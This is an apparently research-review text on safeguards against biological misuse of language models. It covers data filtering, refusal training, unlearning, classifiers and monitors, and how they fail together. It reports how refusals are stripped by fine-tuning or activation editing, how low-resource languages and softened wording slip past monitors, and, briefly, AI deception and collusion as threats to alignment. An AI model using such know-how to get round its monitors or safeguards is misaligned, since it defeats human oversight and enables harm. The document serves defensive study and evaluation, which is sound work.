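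The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

Token removal therefore made refusals easier to teach, while document filtering made them harder. The unfiltered model can't have refused more than half of the health questions, since twice its refusal rate can't exceed 100 percent. The refusal training was fairly weak, so the experiment shows which model learned most from weak training. The differences might be smaller after a developer's full refusal training. The test also didn't include any attempts to get around the refusals.

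Rathi and Radford think that a model trained with token removal learns to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. This is easier than deciding whether a familiar word appears in a toxic context, which would explain why their result differs from the results on toxicity. They tested the idea with simple detectors on the models' activations. Detectors on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as those on the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes all virology from the training data might therefore find it easy to make the model refuse virology questions, but hard to make it refuse questions about weapons while helping with vaccines.

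The reason document filtering lagged is less clear. Medical words scattered through other pages may have remained in the training data. Medicine would then be too familiar to stand out as unknown, but not familiar enough for the model to recognize it reliably. If so, a partly effective filter could be worse for refusals than either a thorough one or none. That would matter because document filtering is otherwise the best default before pretraining.

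### Facts and tendencies

To reconcile these results, EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that a model can learn only from a small share of documents. Filtering would not work for tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without any specific knowledge.

To test this hypothesis, EleutherAI attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one trained on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and considerably more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack. This fits the hypothesis, since filtering out biology text had given strong resistance to fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' distillation results and the medical experiments also fit it. But medicine is a large and common subject,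 so filtering may work even when the knowledge isn't rare.

The studies differ in more than what they removed.

| Study | Weights | Text removed or varied | Safety training before the test | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful text of many kinds | Yes | Complying with a harmful request |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | Toxic forum posts | Steering, preference training or fine-tuning | Writing toxic text, or complying |
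| EleutherAI, biology models | 6.9 billion | Biology related to threats | None, or circuit breaking | Choosing the correct answer |
| Rathi and Radford, refusal test | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Refusal training on health questions | Answering a health question, or refusing an ordinary one |

The last column may explain much of the apparent conflict. Suppose a filtered model answers a virology question wrongly instead of refusing. It passes a test of whether the knowledge was removed but fails a test of whether it declines such requests, so results from the same model could support both conclusions.

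Filtered facts can also remain a risk if a model can infer them from the data that is left. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million weights on invented relations between drugs and their effects. They treated asking what a drug does as legitimate, even if the effect is dangerous, but asking which drug would cause a dangerous effect as harmful. One filter deleted every text that answered the harmful question and kept the descriptions of side effects. The models learned to refuse direct harmful requests, but a prompt attack still succeeded 30.6 percent of the time, and attacks after harmless fine-tuning succeeded 43.2 percent of the time. The attacks worked because the models could reverse the facts they had kept. A wider filter that also deleted descriptions of dangerous side effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions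 fell from 73 to 54 percent.

Real biology is far more complicated than a list of drugs and effects, but it has a similar problem, because a statement about what makes an infection worse can help both a doctor and an attacker. EleutherAI's distinction therefore needs the condition that filtering suits facts the model cannot derive from the remaining text.

A better test of the hypothesis would train three models with the same design and refusal training, and with the same data except for what is filtered out. One would have threat-related biology removed, another toxic text, and the third an equal amount of randomly chosen text. Researchers would repeat this at two or more model sizes, use the same attacks on every model, and record whether each model tried to comply and whether its answer was correct. If the hypothesis is right, filtering biology should reduce correct answers without increasing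 compliance, while filtering toxic text should increase compliance, at every size. If both filters increase compliance, the difference between facts and tendencies came from how earlier studies measured failure. If the pattern changes with size, the small models in the toxicity studies may be a poor guide to larger ones.

### Adding rewritten text, labels and refusals

Maini and colleagues then rewrote moderately harmful text to explain its risks and put it back into the training data, which lowered compliance after the math fine-tuning from the unfiltered model's 38.8 percent to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the most harmful text lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding educational texts about why harmful behavior is wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent.

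They also inserted a warning label throughout harmful text during pretraining. When the model later writes an answer, the software can discard continuations that the model is likely to follow with the label. With this addition, compliance fell to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when the labels appeared only in fine-tuning. Someone with stolen weights can run the model without this software.

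Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when this extra material first appeared, training models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, or for all of it. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. With ordinary text generation, introducing the material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining usually worked best. With label-guided generation, introducing it immediately usually worked best, although a later start gave more protection against an automated prompt attack. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, but Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer.

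Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The model learns to write these verdicts as it answers and to stop after an unsafe one, so it has something like an output classifier built into its weights. In the artificial world, the method reduced the success rates of the two kinds of attack to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with 75 percent accuracy on safe questions. Models with 1.7 billion weights trained this way on web text also resisted prompt attacks better than Maini and colleagues' released model. But the models also differed in training data and post-training, so the verdicts may not account for the whole improvement.

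Some of these refusals survive tampering. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of the released versions of Maini and colleagues' model to suppress refusals, without retraining. The version trained with filtering, rewriting, labels and refusal dialogues still refused most harmful requests. The version with only filtering and rewriting had refused the most before the edit but lost many of its refusals, and filtering alone did not prevent the loss either. Adding either labels or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text reduced the loss. The study tested each version on only 50 harmful requests, so small differences between versions mean little. The result is most relevant to cases where someone has stolen a model's weights.

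A developer cannot apply the whole method to biological weapons, because Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve the facts. This makes sense for the history of a massacre, which the developer wants the model to know about and treat with care. But rewriting a hazardous laboratory procedure would put back the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out.

### What to filter, what to label and what to test again

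For biology, these results favor deleting specific hazardous facts and keeping text that helps a model recognize the subject. A developer could remove technical details, token by token if it can label them well enough, and keep news, history and policy documents about biological weapons, labeled as sensitive. It could also add dialogues in which an assistant refuses realistic requests without giving any technical content. For toxicity and other tendencies, labeling or rewriting examples looks more useful than deleting them. No experiment described here has tested this combination on biology, so a developer should try it on small models first.

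A company that says it filters its training data for safety may be removing something other than hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data, followed by separate safety training. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. Readers can infer little from the filtering it describes about whether the model knows hazardous biology.

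After any removal, the developer should compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one that has had the same post-training, and repeat the following refusal tests:

- **Harmful requests inside and outside the removed subject**, asked directly and with strong prompting. Testers should record whether the model tried to help and whether its answer was correct.
- **Harmless requests near the boundary**, such as questions about vaccines, and ordinary requests on other subjects. The document-filtered model in the medical experiment failed on the ordinary ones.
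- **The same requests after harmless fine-tuning**, if the service offers it. Maini and colleagues' models looked equally safe until then.
- **Harmful requests with the missing passage in the prompt or with search turned on.** Any weakening of refusals has its full effect here.

If the filtered model refuses less reliably, the developer should first add refusal examples about the removed subject and rerun the tests, because this costs far less than pretraining again with a different filter.

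## Causes that make removal and other safeguards fail together

Refusal training and removal can each do well in tests and still fail on the same attempts. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together, such as a flood that stops both a main pump and its backup. A developer who lists the likely causes in advance can test for them and can sometimes change one safeguard so that a given cause no longer affects it.

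### A comparison from alignment research

In October 2025, Dung and Mai made such a list for alignment techniques, which are ways of training AI systems to behave as their developers intend. They chose seven:

- **RLHF**, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer
- **RLAIF**, in which another AI does the rating by written rules
- **Weak-to-strong generalization**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
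- **Debate**, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- **Representation engineering**, which changes how a model represents concepts internally, and which includes circuit breaking
- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals
- **Iterated amplification**, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and then trains them on the results

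The table shows whether each technique might fail under seven conditions: the technique costs more than developers are willing to pay; AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; a model learns early in training to feign good behavior; several systems collude; fine-tuning on one narrow task causes misbehavior in many others; checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it; or a model generalizes from its alignment training in dangerous ways. "Yes" means that the condition can defeat the technique.

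| Technique | High cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Narrow fine-tuning | Hard checking | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
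| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and share almost all their failure modes. All three build on the same sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning and depend on someone being able to judge the model's answers. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that relying on these techniques alone is highly risky. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalization is the only failure mode that clearly defeats both.

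Dung and Mai based the table on argument and call their analysis exploratory. The table also contradicts the text in places. For example, it lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says the technique may be prone to both.

Most of Dung and Mai's conditions concern an AI system that misbehaves on its own, while the safeguards here are meant to stop a person from misusing an obedient one. Two of the conditions, high cost and narrow fine-tuning, also matter for misuse. Dung and Mai don't analyze data filtering or the classifiers on a deployed service. Their verdicts on individual techniques therefore don't carry over, but their method does, and so does their finding that techniques built on the same foundation tend to fail together.

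### Eight causes in a deployed service

The next table applies the method to the safeguards of a closed-weight model. The entries are judgments based on how the safeguards work, so a developer should check them against its own service.

| Cause | Safeguards that can fail together | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| One definition of hazard | Removal, refusals, classifiers, monitoring | Almost nothing |
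| Shared labels or classifiers | Filtering, input and output classifiers | Refusals trained on other examples, human review |
| Weak coverage of a language or format | Refusals, classifiers, unlearning | Filtering, if it covered the hazardous text |
| Text from search or documents | Filtering, input classifier | Output classifier, circuit breaking |
| Harmless-looking parts | Filtering, refusals, classifiers | Monitoring across conversations |
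| Fine-tuning | Refusals, shallow unlearning | Filtering, classifiers, monitoring |
| Stronger reasoning | Filtering, unlearning | Refusals, output classifier, monitoring |
| One team, benchmark or approval | Any of them, because nobody notices the fault | Tests by outsiders |

### One definition of hazard

The system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes a single taxonomy of biological threats, which OpenAI used to train the model's refusals, build the monitors around the model and find accounts for human review. The top category is help with weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use. Below it is high-risk dual-use biology, such as practical help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. The lowest category covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to run an experiment.

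Suppose the company mistakenly puts a hazardous topic in the lowest category of its taxonomy. The model answers questions about the topic, the monitor lets the answers through, and nobody reviews the account. If the company also bases its training-data filter on the taxonomy, the relevant papers stay in the training data. An attacker with no skill can then get the information by asking a plain question.

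Companies share definitions in this way, but nobody has published a count of the hazards those definitions omit. The closest experiment is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers left groups of acceptable-content categories out of the constitution, the written rules behind Anthropic's input and output classifiers. Each omission made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. This is good evidence that a gap in one document can weaken two safeguards, but it doesn't show how much hazardous content gets through when the missing category is hazardous.

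Longer lists of hazards help only up to a point. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model whose training examples all derive from one constitution with 2,940 subcategories. The constitution includes a general policy for harm that fits nowhere else. Such a policy is easy to add, but a classifier may still learn little about a hazard for which it has no specific examples.

A better remedy is a second list written by different people. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using requests that SecureBio itself had decided should be refused. Astra refused 82.9 percent of them, according to OpenAI. On OpenAI's own test prompts, the model without its other safeguards responded safely to 99.8 percent of the severe prompts and 97.0 percent of the dual-use ones. The two tests differ in more than their definitions, and OpenAI may deliberately allow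 some of the remaining 17.1 percent. But a developer should review every request on the second list that was not refused, because each reflects either a disagreement about policy or a failure of all the safeguards at once.

For nuclear weapons, a government agency supplied part of the definition of hazardous content. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude models for a year and then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which the company turned into a classifier. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the hazardous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic generated those prompts from the agency's examples, so the test could not have revealed a topic that the agency had omitted. For biology, a developer could base the data filter on an outside definition and the service's classifiers on the developer's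 own, so that a topic missing from one definition might still be covered by the other.

### The same labels for the filter and the guard

Anthropic's published filter is based on the classifiers that protect its service. Chen and colleagues call the filter they selected a "Finetuned Constitutional classifier" and cite the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper for the method. They don't say whether the filter and the service's classifiers share training examples.

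If the filter and the guard have the same blind spots because they were trained on the same examples, the guard will be weakest where the developer most needs it. Suppose the shared examples include few papers on a particular laboratory technique. The filter gives papers on that technique a low score, so they stay in the training data and the model learns from them. When a user asks about the technique, the guard also gives the model's answer a low score, because it learned from the same examples. A guard with unrelated blind spots would catch most of what the filter missed, but this one would catch very little. It could still do well in a test, because most of the test questions would be about subjects that the filter had already removed.

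A filter and a guard built from the same labels could plausibly miss the same material, but no published experiment has measured how often this happens. Separate labels would reduce the overlap, particularly if different experts wrote them from different sources. A developer could also use different methods, such as a list of technical terms for the filter and a language model for the guard.

Adding a second filtering method doesn't help if it catches the same documents as the first. When Chen and colleagues added a list of sensitive names to their fine-tuned classifier, the filter did not consistently improve. They suspect the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

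### Languages, figures and scanned pages

A request in a language with little training text can get past both refusals and classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study of a widely used model, in which unsafe requests bypassed the safeguards less than 1 percent of the time in English and 79 percent of the time in such languages. Guards have improved since then, and recent ones reportedly cover 17 or even 119 languages. But their training data is largely machine-translated from English safety data, so a topic missing from the English data will be missing in every language.

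*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites evidence that safety training often helps less in languages with fewer resources. It also hypothesizes that some failures are specific to particular requests rather than to a language as a whole, in which case an average score for each language could hide them.

Unlearning in English also typically has limited effects in other languages, according to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken substantially across languages and scripts.

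The language in which unlearning is applied also affects the result. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), one method made the unwanted facts almost inaccessible in every language tested when applied in English or Japanese, but left some of them accessible in other languages when applied in Arabic. Another method, applied in Arabic, mostly preserved the wanted knowledge in Arabic but destroyed nearly all of it in other languages. A low score on the unwanted facts in a second language may therefore reflect general damage rather than successful removal.

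Filtering is different, because changing the language of a question does not give a model facts it never learned. It fails if the hazardous training text was in a language the filter handles badly. Rathi and Radford note that an early language model could produce basic French even though its training data seemed to contain none, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter built for English could likewise miss a foreign-language appendix.

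There is less evidence on formats other than text. OpenAI tests whether Astra responds safely when a disallowed request combines text with an image, but the filtering experiments described so far used only text. A developer that trains on figures or scanned pages should check whether its filter covers them.

More training data helps a guard work across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on English and ten Indian languages, whose F1 score was only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. Those results cover general safety, not specialist biology, so a developer would still need experts to write biology questions in each important language.

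### Text that the model finds or receives

Filtering training data offers little protection when the missing information appears in the prompt, as EleutherAI's open-book test showed. If an agent finds that information through search, an input classifier that screens only the user's message will miss it as well. The answer still has to pass any output classifier. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5, for example, screens the final answer as well as user messages and calls to outside tools.

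That check also makes mistakes. Like Astra's classifiers, the monitor has two stages and blocks an answer only if both flag it. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage recognized 96.0 percent of biology conversations, and the second caught 83.8 percent of the hazardous answers in a deliberately difficult set. If those rates applied to the same conversations and the stages failed independently, about 20 percent of hazardous answers would get through (1 − 0.960 × 0.838). That share is probably lower for ordinary requests, since the second test included examples that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified.

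To reduce the risk, a developer can screen retrieved text before the model receives it and remove hazardous papers from its own search index. The developer should not rely on the training-data filter for either task, because any paper that filter missed would then be in both the model's training data and the index.

### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

A filter checks one document at a time, and a classifier usually checks one exchange or conversation. Both can let through every part of a plan that is dangerous as a whole, and so can a model that accepts or refuses each request separately. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. The same could happen in biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. These are threat researchers' predictions, and there are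 no public figures on how often this happens.

Usage monitoring is the safeguard most likely to hold, because it can cover a longer history. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that its safeguards now make better use of context from several conversations. Anthropic has a tool that summarizes flagged conversations together. When the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, this tool identified them as harmless. But it reviews only conversations that have already been flagged, so it would miss a plan spread entirely across unflagged ones.

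To detect a harmful plan split across several requests, monitoring needs records that link those requests to one person. OpenAI lets companies that build on its API attach an identifier to each of their users, but its agreements with some API customers have it screen answers without keeping them. OpenAI can still block a single hazardous answer for those customers, but it will find it harder to piece together a plan afterwards.

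Removal can help if at least one piece of knowledge needed for a harmful task is rare and clearly hazardous. Without that piece, the harmless ones may be of little use. Deleting every piece would remove a great deal of ordinary biology from the model.

### One fine-tuning run against several safeguards

Fine-tuning is the best-supported common cause in the table. The relearning tests showed that a single fine-tuning run can undo both refusals and shallow unlearning, while filtering withstood fine-tuning much better in EleutherAI's experiments.

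Screening customers' training examples for biology is sensible but covers only part of the problem. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example made models misbehave in many unrelated areas. A biology classifier would probably not flag such examples, because they aren't about biology. Training on them might weaken a model's refusals about biology, but there is no evidence that it would teach the model facts that data filtering had kept out.

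After each customer's training run, the provider can repeat both the unlearning and the refusal training, then test the model before putting it into service. The provider should also keep the output classifier on, because it is a separate model and training the main model does not change it.

### Reasoning that rebuilds missing facts

A capable model may work out a fact missing from its training data, which would defeat both filtering and unlearning. The small drug-and-effect models described earlier could reverse facts that a filter had kept, but that is much simpler than inferring a laboratory method from general biology.

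EleutherAI's filtered models provide only weak direct evidence of how well a current flagship model could fill such gaps, because they have 6.9 billion weights and no training in extended reasoning. What looks like reasoning can also be leftover knowledge, as with the early model's French. To tell the two apart, testers could search the filtered data for the answer and check whether the model succeeds more often when it has more time to reason.

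The risk of both failing together is greater for new hazards. OpenAI's threat model for the level of biological capability it calls Critical involves an expert trying to develop a novel pathogen. A filter can't remove documents that don't exist yet, and a list of known threats may not cover a new design. Removal and the classifiers could then fail for related reasons, although the model's answer would still have to pass the output classifier.

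A wider filter would make such inference harder, but it would also remove more legitimate science. Without one, the developer has to rely on refusals and classifiers that recognize dangerous purposes as well as known agents. The developer should also repeat the removal tests whenever it improves the model's reasoning, even if the training data has not changed.

### One team, one benchmark and one approval

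Poor evaluation can leave faults undetected in every safeguard. Chen et al. and EleutherAI both used material from the WMDP benchmark first to test or train their classifiers and then to evaluate the filtered models. Both groups could therefore have missed a hazard that the benchmark's writers left out.

Outside testers can miss a topic that the developer's policies omit. Four private organizations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria start from whether an attack produces something that OpenAI's policies are meant to block, so an answer on an omitted topic would not count. SecureBio's test was more likely to expose such an omission because SecureBio chose which requests the model should refuse.

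Developers can also reuse a safeguard approved for one product in another without testing it again. GPT-5 used the same monitor models as ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and OpenAI did not retest them for the new release. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier test affects both products.

Automated grading can introduce the same fault into every result. Alotaibi and Ahmed used one AI grader for all the defenses they studied, and they list this as a possible cause of the shared failures they measured. A more capable grader may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

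Pressure to block fewer harmless requests can also weaken several safeguards at once. In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused more of the designated requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship (82.9 against 66.2 percent), but allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3 against 99 percent). If customers complain about blocked work, the same managers may narrow the data filter, make the model refuse less and raise the classifiers' thresholds.

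A developer can reduce these risks by having one group build the safeguards and another choose the test questions, with some questions hidden from the builders. OpenAI shared its biological threat scenarios with trusted outsiders for feedback. Outsiders who write their own scenarios before seeing the company's are more likely to find what it missed.

### Which differences are worth paying for

There is only poor evidence that buying a second guard from another company diversifies a system's safeguards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Ghanem's explanation is that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, so models from different vendors may still share much of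 their background.

Combining safeguards that use different methods looks more promising. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models that each missed about 10.5 percent of the actions missed 5.2 percent together. Pairing one of these models with fixed text-matching rules reduced the share missed to 1.3 percent, although the rules alone missed 13.4 percent. The actions did not involve biology, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. The rules also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside the project, so they would be a poor safeguard by themselves.

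Safeguards that use different methods may still fail on some of the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 71 percent of the association between defenses' failures came from how hard it was to get the undefended model to produce each harmful behavior. They had expected the defenses to fail together because all of them relied on the same underlying model. Replacing that model might therefore help less than concentrating on the requests that get past every defense.

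Much of the case for adding knowledge removal to a classifier is that the two work differently. To keep this advantage, the developer needs to give the filter its own definition of hazard and its own labels. Ghanem points out that no combination of automatic checks can determine whether the definition is right, so people with knowledge of biology have to review it. The drawback of a second definition is that legitimate researchers lose access to whatever either definition excludes, whether the filter keeps it out of the model or a classifier blocks it later.

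## How to measure whether safeguards fail on the same attempts

To find out whether safeguards fail on the same attempts, a developer has to run the same attempts against all of them and keep the result of every attempt. The usual tests don't show this, because they use different questions for each safeguard and report one average for each. Giving the data filter its own labels doesn't show whether it fails on different attempts from the classifiers either.

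### One set of attempts, every combination of safeguards

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the attempts, sort them into types such as crude and expert, and fix the set before anyone sees a result.
2. Run the set against the model with no safeguards, to learn which attempts would succeed if nothing stopped them.
3. Run it against each safeguard alone and then against each combination.
4. For every attempt, record what each safeguard did and whether the user ended up with a useful answer.
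5. Compare the share of attempts on which all the safeguards failed with the product of their separate failure rates, both overall and within each type.
6. Run a set of harmless requests through the same combinations and count those that get no useful answer.

The same records give removal's conditional failure rate, which is the number of attempts that got past every safeguard divided by the number that got past every safeguard other than removal.

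A tester can assess five safeguards without a separate run for each of their 32 combinations. A classifier can log its verdict without blocking anything, and the tester can work out afterwards what it would have stopped. Only changes to the model itself need separate runs. Refusal training and removal can each be present or absent, which makes four models. Running the set of attempts through all four with the classifiers logging covers every combination of refusal training, removal and the classifiers. The tester should still run the final arrangement live, because safeguards can interact in ways that don't show up in the logs. Usage monitoring needs its own exercise, in which testers act as users over days or weeks.

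### Blocked answers and useless answers

Removal makes an answer useless without blocking it, so a tester who counts only refusals would record every success of removal as a failure.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most automated graders then in use gave too much weight to a model's willingness to answer and too little to the quality of its answer. With a grader that counted both, attacks usually scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them.

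Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, kept the two results apart by using harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 WMDP biology questions. They made models refuse these questions, got past the refusals with existing attacks, and checked the answers. They then calculated how much accuracy each attack cost:

loss = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the attack) / accuracy without refusals

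Only questions that the model answered count toward accuracy after the attack. In mathematics, the attacks got past the refusals, but some reduced the model's accuracy by up to 92 percent.

An attack may make a model's answers worse even if no knowledge has been removed from the model. Anthropic's successor to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that two ways of evading its older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science exam from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. If a filtered model answers wrongly under such an attack, the error can be attributed to removal only if an unfiltered model would have answered correctly under the same attack, so the tester needs to run the attack on both.

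Multiple-choice questions suit this measurement poorly, because lucky guesses would make removal appear to fail on about 25 percent of the attempts that reach it. Short written answers avoid this problem. Anthropic counts a longer answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many checklist points as an answer from an unprotected model, and a developer could grade removal by the same standard.

### Seven safeguards around one model

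In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published a study that measured overlap between safeguards attempt by attempt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak refusals. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model produce each of 100 harmful behaviors, and repeated the search three times. They also ran 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

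| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Check for unusual strings | 74% | 8% |
| Detector on early activations | 75% | 15% |
| Detector on middle activations | 73% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model that screens requests and answers | 3% | 26% |
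| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Safeguards can fail together in three senses. An attacker may be able to elicit the same harmful behaviors past two safeguards, using a different prompt for each. A single prompt may get past both. Or an attacker may defeat all the safeguards when they are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three separately because none reliably predicts the others.

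Across behaviors, two safeguards' failures correlated at 0.49 to 0.65 in the 15 pairs without the guard model. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model also correlated at 0.62, because some behaviors are easier to elicit than others. No pair exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates of the baseline. The safeguards tended to fail on the same behaviors, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pairing added to the overlap. Testers need the undefended runs to separate the effect of a pairing from differences in how easy the behaviors are to elicit.

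The test with shared prompts also produced a misleading correlation. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the results for both were those of the undefended model. Their correlation was therefore 1.000, which would normally mean that they have exactly the same weaknesses.

The safeguards stopped fewer attacks together than their separate results suggested. Without the guard model, multiplying the six separate attack success rates gives 14 percent, while counting the behaviors that got past all six in separate attacks gives 47 percent. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57 percent of attacks succeeded, so adding five safeguards to the best one lowered the success rate from 65 percent to 57 percent. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled and attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

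The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but its 3 percent failure rate depended on the attack. A different kind of automated attack got past it 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A developer should therefore never multiply failure rates from different attacks.

The method also stops working when safeguards are strong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, only 15 percent of attacks succeeded with no added safeguards, and none of 300 succeeded against all seven. With so few successes, the correlations were too unstable to interpret. Flagship services are likely to have the same problem, since their developers will see few failures to compare. Developers can loosen the classifiers' thresholds for the test or have skilled testers collect attempts that succeed, but the overlap measured in either case may differ from the overlap at normal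 settings.

### How false refusals accumulate

A request gets through a set of safeguards only if every one of them accepts it, so each new safeguard can block more harmless requests even if it stops no attacks.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. If the refusals had been independent, that number would have been 81, so the safeguards were refusing many of the same requests, which is good when the requests are harmless. But all seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, which can trigger refusals that don't occur in separate tests. On a second set of harmless requests, the combined safeguards refused 398 of 400.

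These rates are high partly because the requests were chosen to look suspicious and the researchers did not tune the system for customers. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, down from 0.38 percent for the earlier system. But most real traffic has nothing to do with biology, so the classifiers could still flag virologists' harmless questions often enough to be a serious problem. A developer should test harmless questions from working biologists as a separate group. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a similar test of a biology safeguard, which refused 1.0 percent of 300 harmless protein prompts and lowered accuracy on a biology exam by at most 0.8 points.

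For removal, the tester should also count the harmless requests that get a wrong answer because the model no longer has the knowledge.

### Monitors that catch what the model already refuses

A classifier adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested how well classifiers do on those requests. An AI model wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, changing how explicit they were but not their intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries.

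Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1 percent of ordinary user messages. Four read the request, and three read the model's activations. The table shows how many indirect requests each caught. The last column covers the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
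|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear detector | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention-based detector | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that mattered. Automated graders still judged at least one answer harmful for 86 percent of the 344 softer requests, and human reviewers found nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. The four monitors that read requests gave similar results for a second model, Qwen3-32B.

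Karne's figures also show how much the apparent overlap depends on the mix of attempts. Across all three levels, the model answered 22 percent of the requests and Qwen3Guard missed 24 percent. If these failures were independent, both would occur on about 5 percent of requests, but they occurred together on about 14 percent, or 2.7 times as many. Among the indirect requests, the ratio is only 1.2 (39 percent observed, 32 percent predicted). Most of the overlap comes from wording, which affects both the model and the monitor. Two testers with different mixes of easy and hard requests could therefore report very different ratios for the same safeguards, so separate results for each type of request are more informative than one overall figure.

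Adding a second monitor helped little once Karne held false alarms constant. With each monitor at its usual setting, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair also flagged 1.8 percent of ordinary messages, and at that false alarm rate the best single monitor missed 116. When Karne limited false alarms to 1 percent in total, the pair missed 163 requests and all seven monitors together missed 184.

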